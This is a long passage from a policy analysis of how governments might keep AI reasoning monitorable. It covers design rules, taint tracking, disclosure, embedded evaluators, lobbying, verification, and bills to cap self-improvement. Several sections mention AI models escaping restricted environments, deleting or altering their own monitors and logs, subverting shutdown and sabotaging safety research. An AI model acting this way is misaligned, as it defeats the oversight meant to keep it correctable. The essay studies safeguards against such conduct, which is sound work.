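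The rule would also have to specify when a developer must repeat the test. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that companies make small changes to their models almost every week. Testing every change would be impractical, but many untested changes could add up to a model very different from the one that passed.

### Rules for the computers around the model

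A government could also regulate what a model can reach. *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (Mickens, 2026) argues that monitoring based on language can never be completely reliable. Models calculate with numbers, and something can get lost whenever a person or a program translates those numbers into words. This applies to a model's written reasoning and to tools that look inside the network for patterns with names like "deception". Developers therefore need safeguards that work even if nobody understands what the model is thinking.

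Mickens recommends taint tracking, in which software labels everything a model produces and follows it through the computer system. The developer decides in advance what the labeled data must never influence. For example, a rule might forbid an agent's output from changing the agent's own monitor, activity logs or permissions. If the agent wrote a program that tried to delete those logs, the system would block the deletion, however innocent the agent's reasoning looked. Mickens also wants outside auditors to check how companies set up these barriers.

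Inspectors could check compliance with such a rule by examining software and settings, and the rule would not become outdated when developers changed the neural network. According to Mickens, these measures would have limited recent incidents in which leading models broke out of restricted environments. They would do less against sabotage within an agent's permitted work, such as a deliberately weak safety experiment. They would also be awkward for companies that want AI to improve their monitoring software, because a person would have to approve each change.

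### How many developers would have to agree?

A developer that keeps its models readable may lose customers to one that doesn't. Delaney, Guest and Araujo treat this as a coordination problem in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The paper considers voluntary agreements between companies, laws or other measures in a single country, and international agreements, and outlines ways to verify compliance with each.

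The choice depends on how the "monitorability tax" compares with the benefit to society. The paper defines this tax as the overall cost to a developer of keeping its models monitorable. If monitorable models cost 5% more to run, a public promise among the leading companies might be enough. If they cost three times as much, any company that broke the promise could undercut the others. A national law would stop that within one country, but its government might then worry about developers abroad and want a treaty.

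Nobody knows how great a disadvantage avoiding latent reasoning will be, and it could change quickly. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend steps that would be useful either way. Developers should improve their monitorability tests and publish the results with each model. Governments should prepare ways to verify compliance in case they later need a law or a treaty. Outside researchers should look for ways to monitor and control new architectures in case efforts to preserve current ones fail.

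This is good advice for a government that does not yet know which rule it will need. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, describes a broader version of the idea called "radical optionality". Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI argue that governments should invest now in tools they might need in a future AI crisis. The risk is that a government keeps preparing instead of deciding, and developers adopt latent reasoning before it acts.

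### Disclosure as a first step

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked AI companies for three kinds of information:

- **Architecture:** companies should regularly publish independently verified information about how much their designs allow models to reason or communicate unseen. Redwood suggests opaque serial depth as a measure that reveals little else about a design.
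- **Test evidence:** companies should publish what they know about how monitorability varies with architecture and training. Outside experts should see the full results, run their own experiments and report publicly, perhaps every six months.
- **Policy:** companies should explain which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would reassure them, and how they weigh performance against monitorability. They should also indicate how much they invest in risky architectures, for example as a share of their research computing.

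The requests cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company never intends to release. This partly addresses the problem of late evidence, because outsiders could learn about a risky architecture while it was still easy to abandon. Companies would not have to show anyone the architecture. Redwood Research thinks it could be enough to interview employees and give them a way to report false statements to the verifier. That would protect trade secrets, but it depends on employees being willing to contradict their employer.

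A limit on depth would miss gradual changes, so Redwood Research also suggests comparing a model's ability without written reasoning to its overall ability. A new technique would deserve attention if it improved ability without written reasoning much more than past progress would predict. draganover asks all leading developers to publish how this ability changes as their models get better at predicting text, as OpenAI has already done.

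*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes that developers give outsiders access to models' reasoning and report four indicators. Naturalness measures whether the reasoning reads like ordinary language, and faithfulness measures whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. Detection measures how well monitors catch misconduct, and uplift measures how much better they do when they can read the reasoning. If a monitor caught 60% of cheating from actions alone and 85% when it could also read the reasoning, the uplift would be 25 percentage points.

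The paper audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already disclose. None of the three reported all four indicators, but every indicator appeared in at least one company's disclosures. Companies therefore can't easily argue that any of the four is impossible to publish. A regulator would still need common tests, because a company could otherwise choose easy ones and report a high detection rate.

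Some evidence suggests that disclosure helps outsiders find problems. Redwood Research could point to a pattern of training errors at Anthropic partly because the company had described one in its report on Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI also published a study of its accidental grading of written reasoning. In Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer assessed OpenAI's evidence and mostly agreed with its analysis. But there is less evidence that disclosure changes what companies build. OpenAI reported Astra's lower monitorability the same day it released the model.

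### Making readable designs more profitable

A government could start by requiring that auditors be able to read the reasoning of any AI system it buys for sensitive work. This would improve oversight of the government's own systems even if nobody else followed, and it would not restrict private companies. It might not change what private companies buy, though, since planned government orders for the Clipper chip did not make private buyers want it. Readable reasoning should be easier to sell, because a bank also wants to know what its AI agents are doing. But a developer could keep one readable model for the government and sell an opaque one to everyone else. If latent reasoning saved a company $2 billion a year in computing costs, the company would not change its main product for a government contract that earned it $100 million.

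Research subsidies would instead reduce the cost of monitorability. Governments could pay for cheaper ways to train readable models, or for tools that read internal numbers. Canada, Germany and Britain already fund research on safer designs that companies were not paying for, but no results yet show whether developers will adopt them. Bakker and Anwar's results suggest that useful methods may still be undiscovered. Early research on catalytic converters eventually proved useful, but carmakers adopted the converters because a law forced them to cut emissions. Research subsidies would make a later rule cheaper but would give developers little reason to use a readable design that still cost more.

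A tax could supply that reason. If latent reasoning saved a developer $2 for every million tokens, a tax of $3 would make the readable model cheaper to run. A company that valued latent reasoning highly, perhaps for designing new materials, could still use it by paying the tax. The government would have to guess the savings, which only the developer knows, and adjust the tax as they changed. If the tax were based on depth, a model that reasoned unseen for 1,000 steps would owe 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one without being 1,000 times as dangerous. Taxes also suit pollution, where each ton adds a little harm, better than they suit rare catastrophes. The company most willing to pay might be the one using the model for the riskiest work. There is no direct evidence about how AI developers would respond to a tax on a design.

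Ball proposes rewarding developers with protection from lawsuits. Private organizations, licensed and supervised by the government, would certify developers that volunteered and met a higher standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims, which are civil lawsuits over harm, when a customer misused their models. Several certifiers would compete so that they could try different standards, and the proposal includes measures to stop them from competing by being lenient. Ball's list of possible safeguards includes research on controlling models and information for the public about their characteristics. The list does not specifically require readable reasoning, but a certifier could add it.

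The proposal is untested, and developers have little reason to join if they already expect to win lawsuits over what their customers do. The tanker law also suggests that liability can make companies more careful, since spills fell sharply before the double-hull rule had taken much effect, so removing liability could make developers less careful about the harm it covers. Ball limits that risk by protecting developers only from claims over customers' misuse. A developer whose model sabotaged a client's systems without being told to would get no protection, so it would still have a financial reason to keep the model's reasoning readable.

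## Would AI developers comply, resist or move elsewhere?

A rule on how AI models reason would apply to a few companies, most of which already say they value readable reasoning. But these companies also keep the details of their models secret and have plenty of money for lobbying. They might weaken the rule before it passed, break it without anyone noticing, or do the restricted work in another country.

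### What developers have promised

The industry's clearest statement on architecture came in January 2026 from the Frontier Model Forum, a body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers prefer, "all else equal", architectures in which a model must write out long chains of reasoning, at least until tools for looking inside the network reveal as much as the written reasoning does. A developer following this advice might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but made its reasoning much harder to read.

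The phrase "all else equal" gives developers a lot of discretion. They are interested in latent reasoning because it could make models better or cheaper, so all else is rarely equal. The Forum also notes that other considerations may override its advice. OpenAI released Astra about seven months later and could argue that it had followed the brief, since it weighed the loss of monitorability against the model's better behavior. Employees can cite such a norm internally, but outsiders would find it very hard to show that a company had broken it.

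The Forum does not recommend publishing models' raw reasoning, because companies might then train models to write more presentable reasoning. A regulator could avoid this problem by having inspectors read the reasoning in confidence.

### How they have lobbied

No law restricts latent reasoning yet, so the best guide to how companies would react is their response to other bills. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down completely. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that the bill would cover any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor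 Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure and which Anthropic had endorsed.

OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Much larger sums now go into elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict state rules on AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in early 2026. It is hard to tell how much the lobbying achieved. Newsom, for instance, said he vetoed SB 1047 because it singled out large, expensive models instead of risky uses.

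The federal government has mostly asked developers to cooperate. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary scheme for such testing and ruled out using it to require licenses. Koonin (2026) recounts in *Regulating AI Development* that Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House then decided not to publish its framework for vetting models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the framework considers monitorability at all.

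Ethereum's miners had much less power than AI developers do, because other people controlled the network's design. AI developers control their own designs and would also bear the cost of a design rule. American carmakers were in a similar position in the 1970s, and they knew more than the regulator about whether they could meet the exhaust limits.

### What an inspector could find out

An inspector can count a tanker's hulls by examining the ship, but would need access to a company's own files to check how many times its AI model runs its layers. Customers cannot count this by using the model, and companies treat their architectures as trade secrets.

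With that access, breaches of a limit on looping would be fairly easy to find, because the instruction to repeat a group of layers has to appear somewhere in the source code. The inspector could also check whether the code matched the model in use by counting operations. An ordinary Transformer performs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses, so a model using 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token, plus some extra for long texts. If the developer's computers were performing 600 billion per token, the inspector could ask whether the model was running its layers three times. Unreadable memories, or messages between copies of a model, might be harder to spot because they could be in separate software.

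Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that a model can do serious damage inside the company before anyone outside has used it. Earlier access would also let an inspector find a prohibited architecture while it was still a prototype.

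In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and gave six METR employees company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They were studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research rather than inspecting architecture, but the work involved similarly sensitive information, including data on training compute and about fifteen staff interviews (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)).

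METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the evaluators' conclusions, but they disclose that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. The chair of a British parliamentary committee then wrote to the company about the redactions. White (2026), replying for Anthropic on December 4, refused to provide the missing material and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Details of a new architecture could also help competitors, so the public would probably get an inspector's conclusions without the evidence behind them.

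On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on their task, they may see source code, partly trained models, training data and monitoring systems, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Two of them have described their conditions in detail, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Their terms and METR's at Anthropic compare as follows:

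| Assessor | Time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Eleven weeks | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and some staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, and Apollo cannot freely publish what employees say |
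| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A few models with their raw reasoning, some internal tests and past transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about models used only inside the company |

All three can at least tell readers when a restriction affected their conclusions. Apollo's assignment is also close to what a design rule would need, because it includes checking whether people could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to undermine the company's safeguards.

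The restrictions would still matter a great deal to a regulator that relied on published reports. Suppose an employee told Apollo that an unreleased model looped six times per token. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, though it could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm it. Transluce could not publish any of its results on that model, even though a new architecture is likely to appear first in internal models. Transluce's complete findings would go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

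In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who often point out things an outsider would miss. She also said that none could read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

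Some critics also doubt the assessors' independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes that METR shares a research center with some AI company staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR had disclosed the shared offices, and these ties did not stop it from publishing a finding that many people found alarming. But an inspector the company can dismiss is in a weak position if the company has something to hide. A government inspector with legal powers would not have that problem, provided the government could hire people with enough technical skill.

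Whistleblowers could expose some breaches that regulators miss. An anonymous source revealed Astra's reported use of recurrent depth before any official did. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but mainly those whose job is to manage such risks. An engineer who knows only that a model loops more than the company admits might not qualify. A design rule would work better if it protected anyone who reported a breach.

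### What the White House accord adds

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company should have controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that makes sure problems are fixed.

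The companies later agreed on dates. By December 31 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for these controls, and they aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

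The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. None of its four layers restricts a model's architecture. An auditor could report that a company's monitors no longer worked well on a new model, but could not order the company to change the model. The accord could make a later law easier to enforce, because the auditors would already know the companies' systems. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

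### Does the difficulty of verification rule out design rules?

Steven Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that no government can control AI development worldwide because nobody can verify compliance. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and weapons-grade material, but a data center that trains language models looks much like one that forecasts the weather. Anyone can also copy a finished model in seconds, and countries would have strong military and economic reasons to cheat.

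A rule on architecture would be even harder to verify than a limit on computing power. Satellites can spot a very large data center and its power supply, but not how many times a model runs its layers. To verify compliance with a treaty against latent reasoning, American and Chinese inspectors would need to see the code of each other's companies. Neither government is likely to agree to that soon.

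Koonin is less pessimistic about rules within one country. He would require developers in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents, and to share them confidentially with a government body. He also sees merit in supervising developers like banks, where examiners can demand changes before a problem becomes a crisis. The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI support him, since they show outsiders can work inside an AI company without making its secrets public.

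Koonin thinks bank supervision works because a bank can't leave. It needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, while an AI company that disliked its supervisors could "relocate, distribute, or open-source". He also writes that a determined developer needs only a credit card and a cloud account. That is true of small models, but training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips. That barrier will weaken over time because the computing power needed for any given ability keeps falling. For now, a supervisor who watched the few companies with that much hardware would cover most frontier development.

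### Could a developer leave?

When China banned cryptocurrency mining, BIT Mining delivered 320 machines to Kazakhstan within a month. Each machine could work by itself anywhere with electricity and internet, and the company could start earning again after plugging in a few.

A frontier training run is much harder to move. It uses thousands of closely connected chips working almost as one computer, often for months, in a building that can power and cool them all. Few such buildings exist, and a new one takes a long time to plan and build. American export controls on advanced chips also make a move to China difficult, but they would do less to prevent a move to a friendly country, and big developers already use data centers in several countries. A company could therefore shift its training abroad over several years, but probably not in a few weeks.

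Moving abroad would not help a developer much if the rule covered every model sold in the country, as American exhaust limits covered every car. The EU can already restrict a model's access to its market and fine the developer a share of its worldwide turnover. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since signed the EU's code of practice. Meta refused to sign, and in 2024 it withheld a new family of models from Europe because of uncertainty about the rules. Companies will sometimes withhold products from a market, but these examples suggest that they are reluctant to leave it entirely.

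Restricting market access would not stop a developer from using a latent-reasoning model for its own research in a country without the rule and selling only readable models elsewhere. This gap mattered less for cars and tankers. Customers would be better protected, but the latent-reasoning model could still sabotage the research or help train the models they bought. To prevent this, a government would have to make the right to sell depend on how the developer builds and uses all its models, including those abroad, and inspectors would need access to them.

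### Models that anyone can download

Most of these limits stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, because people can copy the weights to any country and run the model without the developer's permission. A government could still fine a bank or a cloud company that used a prohibited model, but it probably couldn't stop a criminal from running one on a private server.

The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and trail the leading American models by months. A strict rule in the United States or Europe might therefore protect people from models with unreadable reasoning at a given strength for less than a year, unless China adopted a similar rule. How strict the rule could be would depend on how much it slowed the leading companies. If they were eight months ahead, they would keep most of their lead after a one-month delay, but a ten-month delay would put them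 behind, and their governments would probably abandon the rule.

Redwood Research found that the open-weight models that reason in text appear, so far, to stay within the ordinary range of depth. But the techniques for hidden reasoning are public. Researchers at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, released small looped models called Ouro in 2025, and Google's DiffusionGemma passes internal numbers between rounds of revision. These models are far less capable than the leading ones, but they show that other developers could try recurrent depth without stealing OpenAI's secrets. Making it work in a very large model may still take knowledge that only a few companies have.

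Anyone can examine the architecture of an open-weight model, so a government could notice if Chinese developers began releasing models with much more hidden reasoning, and could then reconsider its own rule. It would get no such warning about models that a Chinese company or the Chinese military kept private.

### Why a developer might want a common rule

A company may want to keep its models readable but fear that a competitor will not. Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year with readable models. If only one switches to latent reasoning, it earns $12 billion and the other earns $7 billion. If both switch, they cut their prices to compete and earn $9 billion each. Each company earns more by switching, whatever the other does, but if both switch, they earn less than if neither had. A $3 billion fine for switching would remove that incentive, so both companies would have reason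 to support it.

Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk made a similar argument in September 2026, when they all said that AI development should slow down. Any of their companies could have slowed down alone, but ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) explains that competition at home and abroad and the pursuit of profit stood in the way, so the companies' proposals depended on cooperation and some government regulation. Altman welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law before addressing safety.

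A law would also be legally safer for the companies than a private agreement, because a court might treat competitors' joint promise not to use a cheaper technology as an illegal restraint on competition. Altman said OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption to work on safety. That is clearly true of steps OpenAI takes alone, but it is less certain for a joint promise to avoid an architecture.

Whether companies would want a common rule depends on how valuable latent reasoning is. If both companies in the example would earn $15 billion after switching, because cheaper models attracted many new customers, neither would want the rule, even though the public might still need it. OpenAI has reportedly built looping into its main model, so a strict limit would cost it more than it would cost a competitor that had not. Honda's cleaner engine undermined other carmakers' claim that they could not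 meet the exhaust limits, and an AI company with a strong readable model could undermine a similar claim by OpenAI. That company would also have a commercial reason to exaggerate how easy the rule was to follow, so a regulator would need to run its own tests of both companies' models.

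## Would steering design make capability caps unnecessary?

Some models might be too dangerous to build or use even if every developer obeyed a design rule, however well people could read the models' reasoning. American lawmakers focused on that problem in late 2026. Their main proposals would limit what AI systems can do, how fast companies may improve them, or when companies may use them. Other people want to combine such limits with pressure for safer designs. Still others want to regulate the companies or prepare society instead of restricting the models.

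### A ban on superintelligence

On September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had safety rules and a process for reviewing models.

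*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence broadly. The term covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, any system that someone could easily modify to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

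The bill also lists six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence, and bans any system that has one of them. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Both are capabilities, so a model could have them even if it never misused them and people could read its reasoning. Sanders and Casar also want the agency to supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Subverting shutdown is partly a matter of behavior, since a model might know how to resist a shutdown and never do it.

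Developers can change how a model tends to behave, or make its misbehavior easier to catch, without changing its abilities. Better monitoring would not make a model that is skilled at hacking legal under the ban on precursors.

Del Schlangen (2026), writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the ban would cover models already in use. The ban's sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or use such a model, even inside a company, and the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

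This is a strong objection to the bill's wording, which, read literally, could make a university researcher a criminal for having downloaded a capable model. It is a weaker objection to the policy, because the sponsors consider today's models dangerous and want to stop companies from building stronger ones. The agency's rules might eventually require monitorable designs, but the sponsors do not mention such designs in their summary.

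Some members of Congress want a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Representative Ro Khanna plans to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). Casar suggested a "skinny bill" on the issue in November and thought it might win some Republican support. His suggestion came just after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's use in research and development.

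### California's limits on self-improvement

Governor Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, now wants stronger powers than that bill contained. On November 18 he released recommendations that would let California cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). The state would also set minimum safety standards and require independent testing during training as well as before release.

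On December 7, State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The bill would cap the share of computing power that a leading company could devote to AI that builds its own successors, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. They would report each month how much computing power went to safety and how much to improving capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the reports. The state's emergency services office would adjust the cap and the waiting period every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five companies moving fastest.

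Accounts differ on when the limits would apply. The first report described a standing cap, but Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) described powers the office could use only after certain findings, such as that AI was advancing too fast for developers to control. The article also reported a bill from State Senator Jerry McNerney that would temporarily pause work on recursive self-improvement, and another that would require outside evaluators to oversee AI development continuously.

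Becker's proposal is closer to a speed limit than to a capability cap, because a company could eventually build a model of any strength but would take longer to do it. A limit on the share of computing power also allows more self-improvement work as a company grows. With a 10% limit, a company with one million chips could use 100,000 for self-improvement, and 200,000 if it bought another million. Officials could correct for this in the quarterly reviews if they kept up with the company's growth.

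Deciding what counts as self-improvement would be harder. Suppose an AI agent trains two small prototypes to find out which architecture is easier to monitor. The experiment is safety research, but it could also show the company how to build a stronger model. The company would want to label it safety work, but if the state counted all such work as self-improvement, the cap could slow the search for monitorable designs.

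### Slowing down to test

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to slow development without a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The law would also let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

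That would be enough time for some of the outside assessments that began in the fall, but not for Apollo Research's four-month assignment at OpenAI. A wait also reduces danger only if someone can act on the evaluators' findings, so the power to block training matters more than the wait's exact length.

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself. The waiting period would mostly burden the leading companies, including Anthropic. But those companies could influence which tests the government accepted, and smaller competitors might struggle to pay for the tests.

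The Senate draft would act later, by letting the government block the release of an unsafe model. The developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were still negotiating the extent of this power in September and had published no text. Blocking releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came from models that OpenAI was testing. The draft would also override state AI laws, while Newsom wants Congress to treat California's framework as a minimum.

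The draft's duty of care comes closer to steering design, because it would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. American courts often ask in product-liability cases whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design. A court might ask the same about a developer that had made its model's reasoning unreadable to save money. But developers would not know whether the duty required readable reasoning until a court or an agency decided, perhaps years after they had chosen an architecture.

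### Combining compute limits with liability

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, would cap computing power and also push developers toward safer kinds of systems. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes two international limits. The first caps the total computation that goes into any model output, including training, at 10^27 operations, which is 100 times the EU's current threshold for extra duties. The other is a limit of 10^20 operations per second while a system runs.

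The second limit is so high that a model with 100 billion parameters could generate about 500 million tokens a second without reaching it. Aguirre mainly wants to prevent a runaway process in which huge systems of connected models become superintelligent.

He admits that computing power is an imperfect stand-in for capability, which is itself an imperfect stand-in for risk. A cap high enough to allow useful AI would still allow some dangerous systems. He therefore adds a second policy for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. Their developers would face strict liability, which means that victims could win compensation without proving carelessness. The liability would also be "joint and several", so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. Systems that lack one of the three properties could qualify for ordinary liability:

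| System | Autonomous | General | Highly capable | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited personal assistant | Yes | Yes | No | Ordinary |
| Self-driving car | Yes | No | At driving | Ordinary, plus existing car rules |
| Powerful system that only answers questions | No | Yes | Yes | Ordinary |
| Powerful general agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strict, with personal criminal liability in some cases |

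Strict liability for developers of powerful general agents would give companies a financial reason to build narrow tools, or predictors like Scientist AI, without requiring either. A developer could also avoid this liability by showing that people can control its agent, and readable reasoning might be part of that evidence.

A company worth $500 billion cannot pay for $5 trillion of damage, so the threat of liability would not make it take the whole risk into account. Aguirre accepts that liability alone cannot prevent large-scale harm. He wants it mainly because lawmakers could introduce it quickly, and he would follow it with a licensing system that requires stronger proof of safety for more capable models.

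Some of the technology for enforcing Aguirre's caps could also help enforce a design rule. He describes "attested training", in which chips produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computing power used to train a model. If an inspector had read code that repeats a group of layers, the proof could confirm that the model was trained with that code. That would partly answer Koonin's objection that nobody can verify compliance, although someone would still have to read the code, and governments would have to trust the chips.

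### Regulating the company or strengthening society

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have regulators focus on the company instead of the individual model. A regulator could examine how a developer protects its models from theft, uses them internally and responds to incidents. This would cover a dangerous prototype that the company never released, and the rules would not need rewriting whenever training methods changed.

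In November, Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its testing adequately. Besides the incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI has acknowledged 79 others in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks. A lawsuit comes after the damage, but a supervisor could demand better controls beforehand.

Regulators could supervise companies and still steer design. A supervisor could question a company's switch to latent reasoning much as a bank examiner questions a risky loan. This approach would suit a technology that changes quickly, but it would give officials a lot of discretion. It would also miss a small company that fine-tuned a powerful model someone else had published.

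In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for making society more resilient to AI misuse and accidents. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few developers because the restrictions would be hard to enforce and one failure at a dominant company could affect everyone. They also point out that a request for a persuasive email often doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so an email filter or a bank's security check has a better chance of stopping the fraud than the model does.

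AI's abilities have grown very quickly since the case for resilience was made, but that case does not depend on slow progress. Better defenses help against any attacker, including one with a downloaded model that no regulator controls. But they can be slow to deploy. A hospital may need years to replace old software, while attackers can start using a new model the day it appears. Email filters and bank checks also do little to stop an AI from sabotaging the research meant to make its successor safe.

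### How far a design rule is itself a cap

Most companies would choose the most monitorable design without a rule if it were also the strongest and cheapest. A design rule therefore changes their behavior mainly when the safer design is weaker or more expensive. Critics of caps who support design rules may thus be accepting what amounts to a partial cap.

Steering design can also limit capabilities. If models with readable reasoning reach each level of ability four months after models without it, a ban on unreadable reasoning would delay every new ability by about four months, which is longer than Amodei's proposed wait. Higher cost can have a similar effect. If a readable model costs 25% more per task, a company with a fixed budget can complete 20% fewer tasks. Hubinger's sabotage test would be a more explicit partial cap.

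A safer design can make an AI system more expensive without making it less capable, just as catalytic converters made cars more expensive without limiting where people could drive. A design rule can also solve the coordination problem among competing developers, or get them to switch if they keep using an unreadable design only because they have built their software around it.

The delay from a design rule also isn't tied to the level at which AI becomes dangerous. The rule would slow progress in translation as much as in hacking, and the delay would shrink as readable designs caught up. If a readable model became able to plan a catastrophe, the rule would still permit that model, and safety would depend on the monitors. A capability cap could stop development below the dangerous level if regulators knew where that level was and could measure it. The main advantage of a design rule over a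 cap is that it can be useful without that knowledge.

### How a compute cap could make models harder to read

A compute cap would give developers who reach it a stronger reason to get more out of the computing power they have. This could encourage techniques that save computation by making less of a model's reasoning visible. Recurrent depth may be one of them, depending on how much written reasoning it replaces.

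A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 200 trillion operations to write 1,000 tokens of reasoning, ignoring the extra work for long texts. Looping the model, so that all its layers run twice per token, doubles the operations per token. If the looped model solved the same problem with 300 tokens, it would use 120 trillion operations, 40% fewer, and a monitor would have 700 fewer tokens to read. If it needed 600 tokens, it would use 240 trillion, and a cap that counted those operations would discourage looping. OpenAI has not published figures that would show which case Astra resembles.

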